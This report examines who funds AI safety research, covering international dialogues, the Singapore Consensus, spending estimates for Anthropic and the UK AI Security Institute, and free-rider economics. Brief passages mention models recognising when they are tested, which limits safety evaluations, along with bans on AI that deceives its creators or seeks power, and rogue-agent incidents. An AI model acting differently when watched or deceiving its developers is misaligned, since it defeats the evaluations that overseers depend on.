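# Paying for AI safety research: joint funding by governments and companies, and who bears the cost

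## How safety research funding became a subject of international talks

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems behave as intended, measuring their dangers, and limiting the harm when they fail or are misused. Universities, non-profit groups, government institutes and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) all do this work. Since 2023, scientists, company staff and officials have met repeatedly to discuss AI risks, and at several meetings they have asked for more research funding. The usual argument is that AI systems and their failures cross borders. A method that stops a model from helping to make a weapon also protects people in countries that paid nothing for it, which is an argument for sharing the cost.

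How to share the cost is much less settled, and people disagree even about what the money is for. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) includes work on norms, policies and institutions in AI safety, along with technical work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a scientific meeting in Singapore, leaves out policy research. A ministry that pays for a study of AI licensing is therefore funding safety work under the first definition but not the second.

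### What the money buys

Three kinds of project from the Singapore document give an idea of the costs. The document includes no cost estimates for them, so the amounts here are illustrative, calculated from assumed prices and staffing.

Research on filtering training data can be very expensive. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on data from which they had removed text about biological hazards. The model was over ten times more resistant to later retraining on that knowledge than models with safeguards added after training. Testing such a filter requires training a model from scratch at least twice, with the filter and without it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens therefore needs 6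 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹), or about 2 × 10²² operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take roughly 14,600 hours, which costs about $36,000 at a rent of $2.50 an hour. A university can afford that, but a run with a hundred times as many parameters and a hundred times as much text costs about $360 million.

Attacking finished models is cheaper because nobody has to train a model. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. The organisers need access to the systems, computing time, and people to check the entries. At two minutes an entry, checking 60,000 takes 2,000 hours, about a working year for one person.

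In "uplift studies", researchers measure how much an AI system helps people with a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack, by comparing people who have the system with people who do not. These studies spend almost nothing on compute, the processing power needed to train, run and study AI models, but they need a lot of labour. Fifty participants working for two weeks each put in a hundred weeks, and the biologists who design the tasks and judge the answers must also be paid.

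The kind of resource a payer can give matters, as well as the amount. Frontier developers have money, compute and the models themselves. Governments have tax revenue, and some run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and do or fund safety research. Foundations and rich donors can pay for salaries and grants without a legislature's approval. Cloud and chip companies can give researchers computing time, which is very useful to a team that filters training data but of little use to one that runs an uplift study.

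### Who meets, and what they can promise

Two requests for AI safety funding came in October 2023, shortly before governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. A group of leading AI researchers published a paper asking companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research funding on safety and ethical use, Carrier Management (2023) reported a week before the summit. The other request came from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West.

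The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened that first dialogue with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The non-profit FAR.AI organised it with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI staff in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Zhang wanted governments and AI companies to "invest heavily" in safety research and engineering, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a fifth dialogue, held after the 2025 meeting in Shanghai.

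| Dialogue | Date | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | October 2023 | Coordinated safety research and governance, with a fixed share of research budgets for safety |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | A ban on systems that replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees, and more funding, including for verification research |
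| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safety assurance from developers, red lines that others can verify, and systems that are safe by design |
| London | Announced 3 June 2026 | Joint prevention by states of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Most but not all signatories are academics. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher and an official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority signed in Venice. Their signatures do not bind their employers. The dialogues closely resemble what diplomats call track II talks. Guest and colleagues explain that participants in such talks may have close contacts in government but speak for themselves. They warn that participants should understand the limits of each other's influence, since trust suffers when a participant's institution later acts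 against what that participant said. They also expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants have to theirs, which may limit what the Chinese participants can say.

What can such a meeting achieve, then? Guest and colleagues hope for better-informed decisions and a stepping stone to formal cooperation. They also see value in a published statement. If each side avoids safety measures because it expects the other to do nothing, evidence that experts in both countries share the worry could shift that expectation. This is plausible, and they point to expert networks that seem to have helped nuclear arms control. They are not disinterested, however: Fynn Heide, one of the three, went on to co-found the Safe AI Forum, which supports the dialogues. (The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, which at least keeps one set of possible payers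 from sponsoring the talks about what they should pay.)

After the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the statement, but it does not mention any commitment of money.

At government summits, by contrast, delegates speak for states and can agree to set something up. The nations at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit mandated a series of scientific reviews. For the latest, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and over 100 experts contributed, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026). The review is a joint product, but it synthesizes existing evidence and provides no grants to laboratories.

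A minister who supports safety research in principle at a summit still needs a budget decision at home to fund it, and safety competes there with other government priorities. The organisers of one intergovernmental session in the summer of 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This gives some reason to doubt that public budgets will carry the cost of safety research.

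At a session of India's AI Impact Summit in 2026, the moderator asked for specific actions for the next twelve months. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, named better testing tools and an update of the Singapore Consensus. Her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, named lasting institutions, and Mathias Cormann of the OECD wanted a rapid catch-up on all fronts. The summary in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* includes no sum of money for any of these proposals.

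### The Singapore Consensus

On 18 and 19 May 2026, Singapore held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which produced the update Teo had wanted. More than 100 participants from 13 countries took part. The drafters worked from the international safety report and other research agendas, then revised the text over several rounds of comments. The steering committee included all four founders of the scientists' dialogues, the head of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body founded by frontier developers), and an official of the Infocomm Media Development Authority.

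The contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, and from universities and non-profit groups. Many possible funders were therefore represented, but mostly by people who do, manage or advise on research. No contributor is listed as affiliated with a finance ministry or with Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips.

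The organisers aim to drive private and public investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with advances in capability. They report that revenue from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year and that AI investment in 2026 is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, but they give no figure for safety research. It is also unclear how a funder would know whether safety was keeping pace. The contributors say someone still has to develop basic measures, including one for whether automated safety research is keeping up with automated capability research.

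The contributors do give funders an overview of the field, which they divide into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse. Under most headings they note recent progress, the strengths of current methods and the remaining difficulties. In a separate note, written partly to inform research funding, they sort the same work into seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control.

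The entries give candid assessments that could guide funding decisions. The contributors judge the science on child sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature and see standards and adoption as the obstacles, so another research grant there may achieve little. They doubt that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, yet outperforms simpler methods in practice. They caution that techniques for overseeing very capable systems can also help developers build more capable ones, and warn against "safetywashing", the use of safety to justify work with no net safety benefit. But they think better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within months. Some existing tests no longer work properly. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that it could not get reliable evidence of alignment from one Claude model because its outputs so often expressed awareness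 of being tested.

The most useful idea in the document for joint funding is the "area of mutual interest": research on which competitors can cooperate at little cost to their own position. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders and still cooperate on aviation safety information. The contributors put several AI projects in this class:

- shared filters that keep weapons protocols and abuse material out of training data, which no developer wants there anyway
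- common thresholds for unacceptable risk
- shared reporting of incidents
- chip features that let one party prove to another what it is running, without revealing trade secrets

These are sensible areas to look for rivals who might share costs, but they may still not do so, because a company can welcome a shared filter and prefer that someone else build it.

The main report does not specify a sum, a payer or a fund. It does not rank the priorities either, and the contributors admit that they disagree about how to do so. They describe the text as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", which is probably why more than 100 people with such different employers could agree on it. Fewer would have signed a text that set out how much OpenAI, Alibaba and the British government each owed.

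The contributors also give a reason not to rely too heavily on research funding. They think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that market incentives were too weak to make companies use them. They stop short of calling scientific progress the main bottleneck. If they are right, some of the money requested for research would do more good if spent on standards, audits and enforcement. The argument is weaker where no adequate method exists yet, as with models that recognise when they are being tested.

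The first edition came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the hosts' article on the OECD's AI policy site, puts attendance at over 100 experts from 11 countries. The first edition had three main areas, with resilience as a small part of control, and its planning committee was academic, with no industry body on it. It called for "accelerated investment" in safety, which the 2026 version changed to "accelerated public and private investment". Apart from that change and the note for funders, little else in the text moved towards saying who should pay.

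### A call, a pledge and a payment

Calls for investment tend to combine the questions of how much to spend, what work to fund, and who should pay. The first dialogue's statement (IDAIS, 2023) answers all three in one sentence. It calls on leading developers to commit a third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety and governance research in at least the same proportion. A reader can accept one of these answers and reject the others. A finance minister might agree that tests for dangerous capabilities need much more work but insist that the companies selling the models pay for it. A company might accept the duty to pay but dispute the figure of one third. The Singapore contributors discuss what work is needed at length but say little about how much to spend or who should pay.

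All of these documents are calls, or requests for spending, usually by another party. A pledge, or spending commitment, is a promise by a party that controls a budget to spend a stated sum or share of it. A payment occurs when money, staff time or compute reaches the researchers. The amount paid can be much smaller than the amount pledged. Suppose a government pledges $100 million over five years and awards $30 million in the first year, of which researchers spend $10 million by December. Its press office can truthfully report any of the three figures and will probably report the largest.

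## Who pays now, how much, and whether it is enough

There is no agreed total for global spending on AI safety research. Frontier developers probably spend the most, but they do not publish their safety budgets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote a draft prospectus in 2026 before selling shares to the public. Roughly 80 of the draft's 261 pages of main text dealt with risks, but it gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Any estimate of the total has to combine computing time, published papers, government budgets and grants, which measure different things.

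### Why the totals disagree

Spending on AI safety is hard to measure, largely because it is unclear what counts as "safety". Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably prevents accidents and also helps sell subscriptions. Security work that stops thieves from copying a model protects both the public and the company's property. A company could reasonably count such work as safety spending or leave it out.

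Take an invented developer that spends $5 billion a year on research and development. Its costs below run from the narrowest idea of safety research to the widest. ("Alignment" is the work of making a system pursue the goals its developers intend.)

| What the company counts | Added cost | Running total | Share of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment, interpretability and human control | $200 million | $200 million | 4% |
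| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $100 million | $300 million | 6% |
| Protection of models against theft | $200 million | $500 million | 10% |
| Content filtering and monitoring for abuse | $300 million | $800 million | 16% |
| Product reliability | $700 million | $1.5 billion | 30% |

The company does the same work in every row, but it can report 4% or 30% depending on what it counts as safety. The widest count comes close to the third that scientists asked for in 2023. The percentage also depends on the denominator. An accountant might treat filtering and security as running costs and divide by everything the company spends. If total spending is $12 billion, the range becomes 1.7% to 12.5%.

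Compute makes this worse. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a company filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Suppose $140 million of the first $200 million is computing time and $60 million is pay. If a company never charges the cost of such a pool to the teams that use it, only the $60 million appears in its accounts as safety spending, and the safety share drops to 1.2%.

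### Developers

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. This included alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The company calls the figure conservative because it counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure covers only one week, and Anthropic classified the compute itself. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company promises to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, but they are not yet doing so.

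Anthropic's accounts allow a rough conversion into money:

safety compute cost = compute bill × share of compute used for research × 6%

The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The share of compute used for research is the least certain part of the estimate. If research took half, safety compute cost about $270 million over the six months. If research took all of it, the cost was about $540 million, which is an upper limit. Gan reports that at least 73% of the compute spending in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers. A research share of 73% would put the cost of safety compute at about $390 million. These estimates assume that the July week was typical and that an hour of computing costs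 the same whoever uses it, and they exclude salaries.

By a crude estimate, a single company may have spent about as much on safety compute in six months as the British government set aside in 2025 to fund its AI Security Institute for four years.

 

Gan's own model assumes a safety share of 5%, so that figure is not a second measurement supporting Anthropic's 6%.

Another method is to count papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers generative AI publications from January 2020 to March 2025 and divides the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Of the 1,272 papers credited to AI companies, 255 (20%) dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 438 (14%) of the 3,140 credited to universities. The companies' 20% share of papers is far higher than the 6% share of research compute, but both figures could be right, because a safety paper may need little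 compute and a company can publish its safety results while keeping the methods behind its next model secret. The safety share of papers can therefore rise even if a company does no extra safety work.

The simplest method is to count the people on safety teams and multiply by the cost of employing them. For the invented developer, 120 researchers at $500,000 each would come to $60 million, but that leaves out compute. This omission is serious at a real company. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Job titles can also be misleading, since an engineer may spend half her week on a monitoring tool and the rest on the product.

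### Governments and foundations

Britain has the clearest public figures. The June 2025 spending review gave the AI Security Institute £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers 2026-27 to 2029-30. Spread evenly over those four years, the institute's share would be £60 million a year.

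In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't specify the period the money covers. If it covers the same four years, the institute's average funding rises to £90 million a year. If it covers only one or two years, the annual increase is much larger.

The institute's increase is £120 million, or about $161 million. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, gave the right amount but in euros instead of pounds. The article made the same mistake with the new biosecurity laboratory, converting 100 million euros into $134 million, which is what £100 million was worth at the rate of £0.7472 to the dollar in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

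The same announcement repeats the invented company's problem on a national scale. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million for "AI security", a total that includes biosecurity, cyber defence and a centre that looks for software vulnerabilities. CNA's headline figure of $800 million, about £600 million, also includes a chip design academy and investment in robotics companies. Reading the headline figure as money for safety research overstates the institute's increase fivefold.

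Reid calls the British institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates advanced models. Most of its counterparts belong to larger bodies, so their budgets are harder to isolate. Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 for the American centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute in 2024. Singapore's grew out of a university centre for trustworthy technology that received S$50 million in 2022, and some of that centre's work lies outside AI safety. Japan's institute sits within a government technology agency and Korea's within a large state research institute. The EU's AI Office also enforces a law, so its total budget would overstate its research spending. China has a network of existing institutions, and its safety spending is spread across the budgets of universities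 and state laboratories.

This report relies on a dated figure for foundation funding. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) puts the AI safety allocation of Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, at $46 million in 2023. The paper compares this with roughly $330 billion, 1% of the assets that hedge funds, private equity, sovereign wealth funds and American pension funds manage. The larger sum doesn't show how much research funding is possible, because a pension fund that prefers to own careful companies isn't paying for research by doing so.

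Adding up these amounts would count some money twice. The British institute launched a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, according to DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. A grant from that fund may appear both in the institute's budget and in a university's research income. Company donations to a government-run fund raise the same problem.

| Payer | Amount | Period and status | Method | Main uncertainty |
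|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $270–540 million, compute only | First half of 2026, estimated | Compute bill × research share × 6% | One sample week; research share unknown |
| AI companies together | 20% of generative AI papers | January 2020 to March 2025, published | Paper count divided among institutions | Papers are a poor guide to money |
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million (about $321 million) | 2026-27 to 2029-30, allocated | Government budget | Spending by year |
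| UK AI Security Institute, increase | £120 million (about $161 million) | October 2026, announced | Government budget | No period stated |
| US centre | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2024, allowed by Congress | Government budget | Old figure |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024, announced | Government budget | Amount spent so far |
| Singapore's host centre | S$50 million | 2022, announced | Government budget | Includes other work |
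| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | 2023, allocated | Grant total | Old figure; one foundation |
| For comparison: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | 2026, planned | Company capital spending plans | Includes spending unrelated to AI |

The capital spending figure comes from Tom's Hardware (2026), which reported a count made after the companies' first-quarter results. Even $5 billion a year for safety research, well above anything the other rows support, would be 0.7% of that figure. The gap is large, but the two sums pay for different things. Capital spending buys buildings and chips that last for years, many of which serve paying customers. Safety research spending goes mostly to salaries and computing time within one year. Some of the chips will also run safety experiments, so the two sums partly overlap. A developer's research budget would be a fairer comparison,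 if developers published it.

### Is it enough?

At 6%, Anthropic used about sixteen units of research compute on other work for each unit it used on safety. Safety research usually needs less compute than training large models, as Infobae notes, so a low share doesn't by itself show that safety is neglected. If 30 of 100 researchers work on safety and use one unit of compute each, while the other 70 work on capability and use seven units each, safety has 30% of the staff but uses only 30 of 520 units, just under 6%.

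Bengio and colleagues make a similar comparison for societal resilience in the 2026 international safety report, and conclude that known funding is small beside AI investment. They list $50 million from OpenAI for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects, and up to £4 million in seed grants from the British institute. The total is about $65 million. Private investment in generative AI was about 500 times as much in 2024, at $33.9 billion, and the Stargate data-centre project has pledges of $500 billion over four years.

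They are right about those three payments, most of which do not fund technical research. But their list also includes the OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion for causes that include technical solutions for resilience. If 1% of the pledge went to resilience work, that would be nearly four times the other three payments combined. The conclusion depends heavily on how the foundation divides the money and when it pays.

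The difference in growth rates is more worrying for public funders. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill nearly quadrupled in a year, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the same period of 2026. If the company held safety at 6% of research compute, its safety compute would grow along with the rest. Government budgets don't grow that way. The October increase adds half to the British institute's allocation, and that allocation covers four years. If developers doubled their spending every year and the institute's budget stayed flat, the ratio of its budget to their spending would fall to an eighth of its original level after three years.

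A public institute probably needs to spend more on testing as companies release more models, because each new model needs new tests and some tests need expensive access to it. Work on a monitoring method that carries over from one model to the next may not need the same growth in funding. A funder could reasonably tie only its testing budget to the pace of new models.

The number of proposals that met reviewers' quality bar but found no funding would be more direct evidence of a shortage. Acceptance rates are a poor substitute because weak applications lower them, and a team rejected by one fund may get money from another. Quinn reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI* that the Alignment Project, a shared grant programme led by the British institute, made over £27 million available across a first group of sixty projects. These figures cover only funded work, so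 they reveal little about how much good work went unfunded.

Caps on grant size also hide demand for funding. The British Challenge Fund pays at most £200,000 (about $268,000) a project. Comparing two small models to test a data filter costs about $73,000 in compute, so a full grant covers three such comparisons and leaves less than $50,000 for salaries. Researchers who want to test the filter on a model a hundred times larger will not apply, so their need can't be counted from rejected proposals.

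Other hazardous industries spend a larger share on safety where the law requires it. In *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) estimated that companies spent about $1.4 billion for each newly approved drug, including the cost of failures, and that $965 million of this, nearly 70%, went to human trials. But trials also test whether a drug works, which an AI developer would call product development. Regulators know what a drug trial must measure and can refuse a drug without one. No equivalent trial exists for a general-purpose AI model, so spending the same share would not give an AI company the same assurance. The drug industry is better evidence of how much compulsory testing can make companies spend than of how much AI safety research should cost.

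I find... 

known problems without a funder more persuasive than any ratio, because they point to particular work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found company papers concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. Companies gave low priority to risks that appear after deployment, and research on the safety of AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, was notably absent up to March 2025. Governments have begun to respond. The British Budget of 2026 included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, which still leaves someone else to pay for research on preventing them.

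A problem can also remain unsolved despite ample funding. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus describes a model's ability to recognise a test as a "significant limitation" on the company's safety assessments. Anthropic has money, staff and full access to its own models, so a lack of money is probably not the only reason the problem persists.

### The case that money is not the main shortage

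Skilled people may be scarcer than money. Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for researchers as well as for compute and funds. If the number of capable safety researchers is fixed this year, a new grant programme will mostly raise their pay or move them between employers. Suppose a government pays a university to hire five people from a company's safety team, and the company does not replace them. The university's output rises, the company's falls, and the grant has low additionality, meaning it adds little research that would not have happened anyway. This is a strong objection to suddenly doubling budgets, but a much weaker one to a five-year programme, which can train new people and attract researchers from other fields.

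Access to models is harder to buy. An outside team with a large grant may still be unable to examine a model's internal workings if the developer refuses. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, but credits normally pay for using a model, not for examining its internal workings. For research that needs that access, an agreement with a developer may be more useful than another million pounds.

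Some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, a method that gets a model to faithfully follow complicated instructions reduces accidents and also improves the product. This weakens the case for subsidizing such research, because the developer already has a commercial reason to pay for it and because it may hasten the arrival of the more dangerous systems it was meant to make safe. It does not weaken the case for subsidizing work with little commercial value, such as uplift studies.

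Developers may also be doing the most useful work already. They can study unreleased models, repeat an experiment at full scale, and watch how a safeguard performs with real customers, none of which an academic grant makes possible. But developers choose their own topics and decide which results to publish, and the gaps in the published research suggest that their choices do not cover everything the public needs. Outside funding looks most valuable where a developer has little reason to do the work or good reason to withhold the results.

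Gan tries to estimate how much extra safety research would reduce the danger, using an economic model of a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In his main scenario, the company finishes a rapid 18-month advance, and the chance of a catastrophe along the way is 75% when safety research gets 5% of the compute. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the risk in every later month, but with diminishing returns. The part of learning that depends on dedicated compute rises with the square root of the safety share, so nearly tripling the share raises that part of learning by about 70%.

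Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising the safety share to 14.8%, at the customers' expense, cuts that chance to about 58%. If the company uses more of the safety compute early, at the same total cost to customers, the chance falls to 51%, because knowledge gained early helps while more of the danger is still ahead. When Gan starts from a 25% chance, using more of the compute early lowers it to 14%.

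These results are not forecasts, because Gan takes the starting risk from a scenario and assumes that safety research works, which a sceptic would dispute. He also finds that extra safety compute adds relatively little when much safety progress happens without it. The point about timing is more useful to a funder. If research takes years to pay off and dangerous systems are close, £120 million now could be worth more than a larger sum in 2030.

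### When AI systems do the research

Automated research could ease the shortage of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings through a common forum. Two human researchers closed 23% of the task's performance gap in a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

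The agents cost about $22.50 an hour. If the two humans each worked 40 hours at an assumed cost of $200 an hour, they cost $16,000 in total, so the agents achieved about four times as much for a similar price. However, the humans had far fewer hours and might have gone further in a month. The task also had a score, which lets agents try hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that raise it. This approach suits only some safety problems, because there is no such score for whether a model is hiding its intentions or whether a test will still work on next year's systems.

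If the British institute spent its whole £120 million increase on projects of this kind, at $18,000 each, it could buy about 8,900. If a senior researcher took two weeks to check each result, or about 25 a year, checking them all would take more than 350 years of one researcher's work. The institute would have far too few people to determine which results to believe. More money would still help, but more of it would have to go to checking results and designing problems whose answers are easy to check.

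Replicating published safety research may be an early bargain for funders. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20% of the time in 2024, on a benchmark that supplies the original code and data, and reached the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later. A foundation could pay for AI agents to rerun a large share of published safety experiments and send the failures to human experts. The work is dull and academics get little credit for it, so funding would probably produce replications that wouldn't otherwise be done.

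Anthropic already uses AI agents more heavily for safety than for its other research. Safety accounted for 12% of the compute in research carried out by AI, but 6% of all research compute, so the share of compute used by agents was twice as high in safety as in research overall. But agents speed up capability research too. Soni reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from 1% in March. If agents make both kinds of research cheaper, safety does not catch up unless someone directs more of the agents' time to it. Developers decide that for their own agents, and they also set the price and terms on which a government or foundation can use them.

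## Why companies and countries spend too little on their own

A government or company can believe that safety research is well worth its cost and still have good reason not to pay for it. The usual explanation is that the research is a public good, meaning that nobody can shut others out of its benefits and one party's use leaves no less for the rest. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes the statement in which scientists at the Venice dialogue used that term. Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

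### Ten countries and a billion dollars

Suppose an AI accident would cost each of ten countries $10 billion, and research costing $1 billion would lower its probability by five percentage points. Each country's expected gain is 5% of $10 billion, or $0.5 billion, so none of them will pay $1 billion alone. Their combined expected gain is $5 billion, five times the cost of the research.

If all ten countries share the cost equally, each pays $100 million and comes out $400 million ahead. A country that refuses to pay does even better, as long as the others keep paying.

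| Countries paying | Cost to each payer | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | $400 million | – |
| 9 | $111 million | $389 million | $500 million |
| 3 | $333 million | $167 million | $500 million |
| 2 | $500 million | Nothing | $500 million |
| 1 | $1 billion | Loss of $500 million | $500 million |

Refusing to pay becomes riskier as other countries stop paying. If one of the last three payers leaves, the other two only break even and may well stop too, so each of the three has a reason to stay. But every country would rather be among the seven that pay nothing.

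The incentive to contribute disappears if the research comes in small pieces, as most research does. Suppose the programme is divided into ten projects of $100 million, each of which lowers the probability by half a percentage point. A country that funds one project gets back $50 million in expected safety, whatever the others do. It is therefore $50 million better off refusing, although the group then loses $500 million in expected safety.

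Now suppose one country would bear $55 billion of the loss and the other nine $5 billion each, so the total is still $100 billion. The exposed country gains $2.75 billion from the original programme, so it pays the whole $1 billion and the others benefit without paying. However, it will stop spending too early for the group. If a second $1 billion would lower the probability by another 1.5 percentage points, the group would gain $1.5 billion, but the exposed country would gain only $825 million and so would decline to fund it alone. The other nine could cover the missing $175 million and still have a net gain of $500 million.

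This assumes that the countries agree on the numbers. A finance ministry that expects the research to lower the probability by only half a percentage point would expect a total gain of $0.5 billion at a cost of $1 billion. It would refuse to pay even if it cared about all ten countries equally, and outsiders could not distinguish its refusal from free riding.

Free riding is also a weaker explanation for large, rich countries. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from people's willingness to pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the scenarios he models, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even with no value placed on future generations. For the United States, with an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that would be about $300 billion a year,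 and no government spends anything close to that on AI safety. The result depends on how well the spending works. But if Jones is roughly right, a large country could justify a big programme by the benefit to its own citizens, so its failure to fund one must have other causes, such as doubt about the research or competition with its rivals.

### What a company leaves out

Companies have the same free-riding problem and several others. One is that much of the harm falls on outsiders. If a developer worth $50 billion has a system that could cause a $500 billion accident, lowering the probability by one percentage point is worth $5 billion to everyone together. It is worth at most $0.5 billion to the company, which cannot lose more than it has (lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof"). The company would therefore turn down research that achieved this reduction for $1 billion, even though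 the public should want it.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes a complication: a company that expects to go bankrupt after an accident is partly spending its victims' money when it pays for precautions, so precautions look cheaper to it. He thinks this matters little for rare catastrophes. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, though his employer did not fund the article.)

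Companies don't always pay for smaller harms either. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, a person whose face appears in a fake intimate image suffers the distress and social harm, and may never learn which system produced the image.

Even when safety research benefits companies, the one that paid for it may get only part of the benefit. Economists call the benefit to those who didn't pay a spillover. For example, a rival can read a paper about a new monitoring method or hire one of the people who developed it. Trout cites research showing that spillovers are more common for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for tangible ones.

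Research also has to be paid for in advance, and its cost is the same however many customers it protects. Suppose a method costs $100 million to develop and saves $2 in accident costs for each of 100 million customers. A monopolist would spend $100 million to save $200 million. If four equal companies shared the market, each would save only $50 million, so none would develop the method alone, even if it could keep the result secret.

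Safety work can also make a company lose its lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers competing to reach very advanced AI first. If a developer cuts the share of its compute devoted to capability research from 50% to 25%, it arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay could lose it the market, while the added safety benefits all three. Each developer counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, but it keeps the full advantage of arriving early.

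The developers in Gan's model finish in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a rule that maximised their joint payoff. He attributes most of the difference in incentives between the two cases to the contest for first place. This finding partly reflects how he set up the model, because he chose the strength of the contest to make the developers race at the speed he had assumed.

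Some experimental evidence suggests that a developer in second place would be unlikely to fund safety work voluntarily. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. People playing a game are a rough stand-in for a company's board.

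Rivalry between states has similar effects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would divert time and money from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it.

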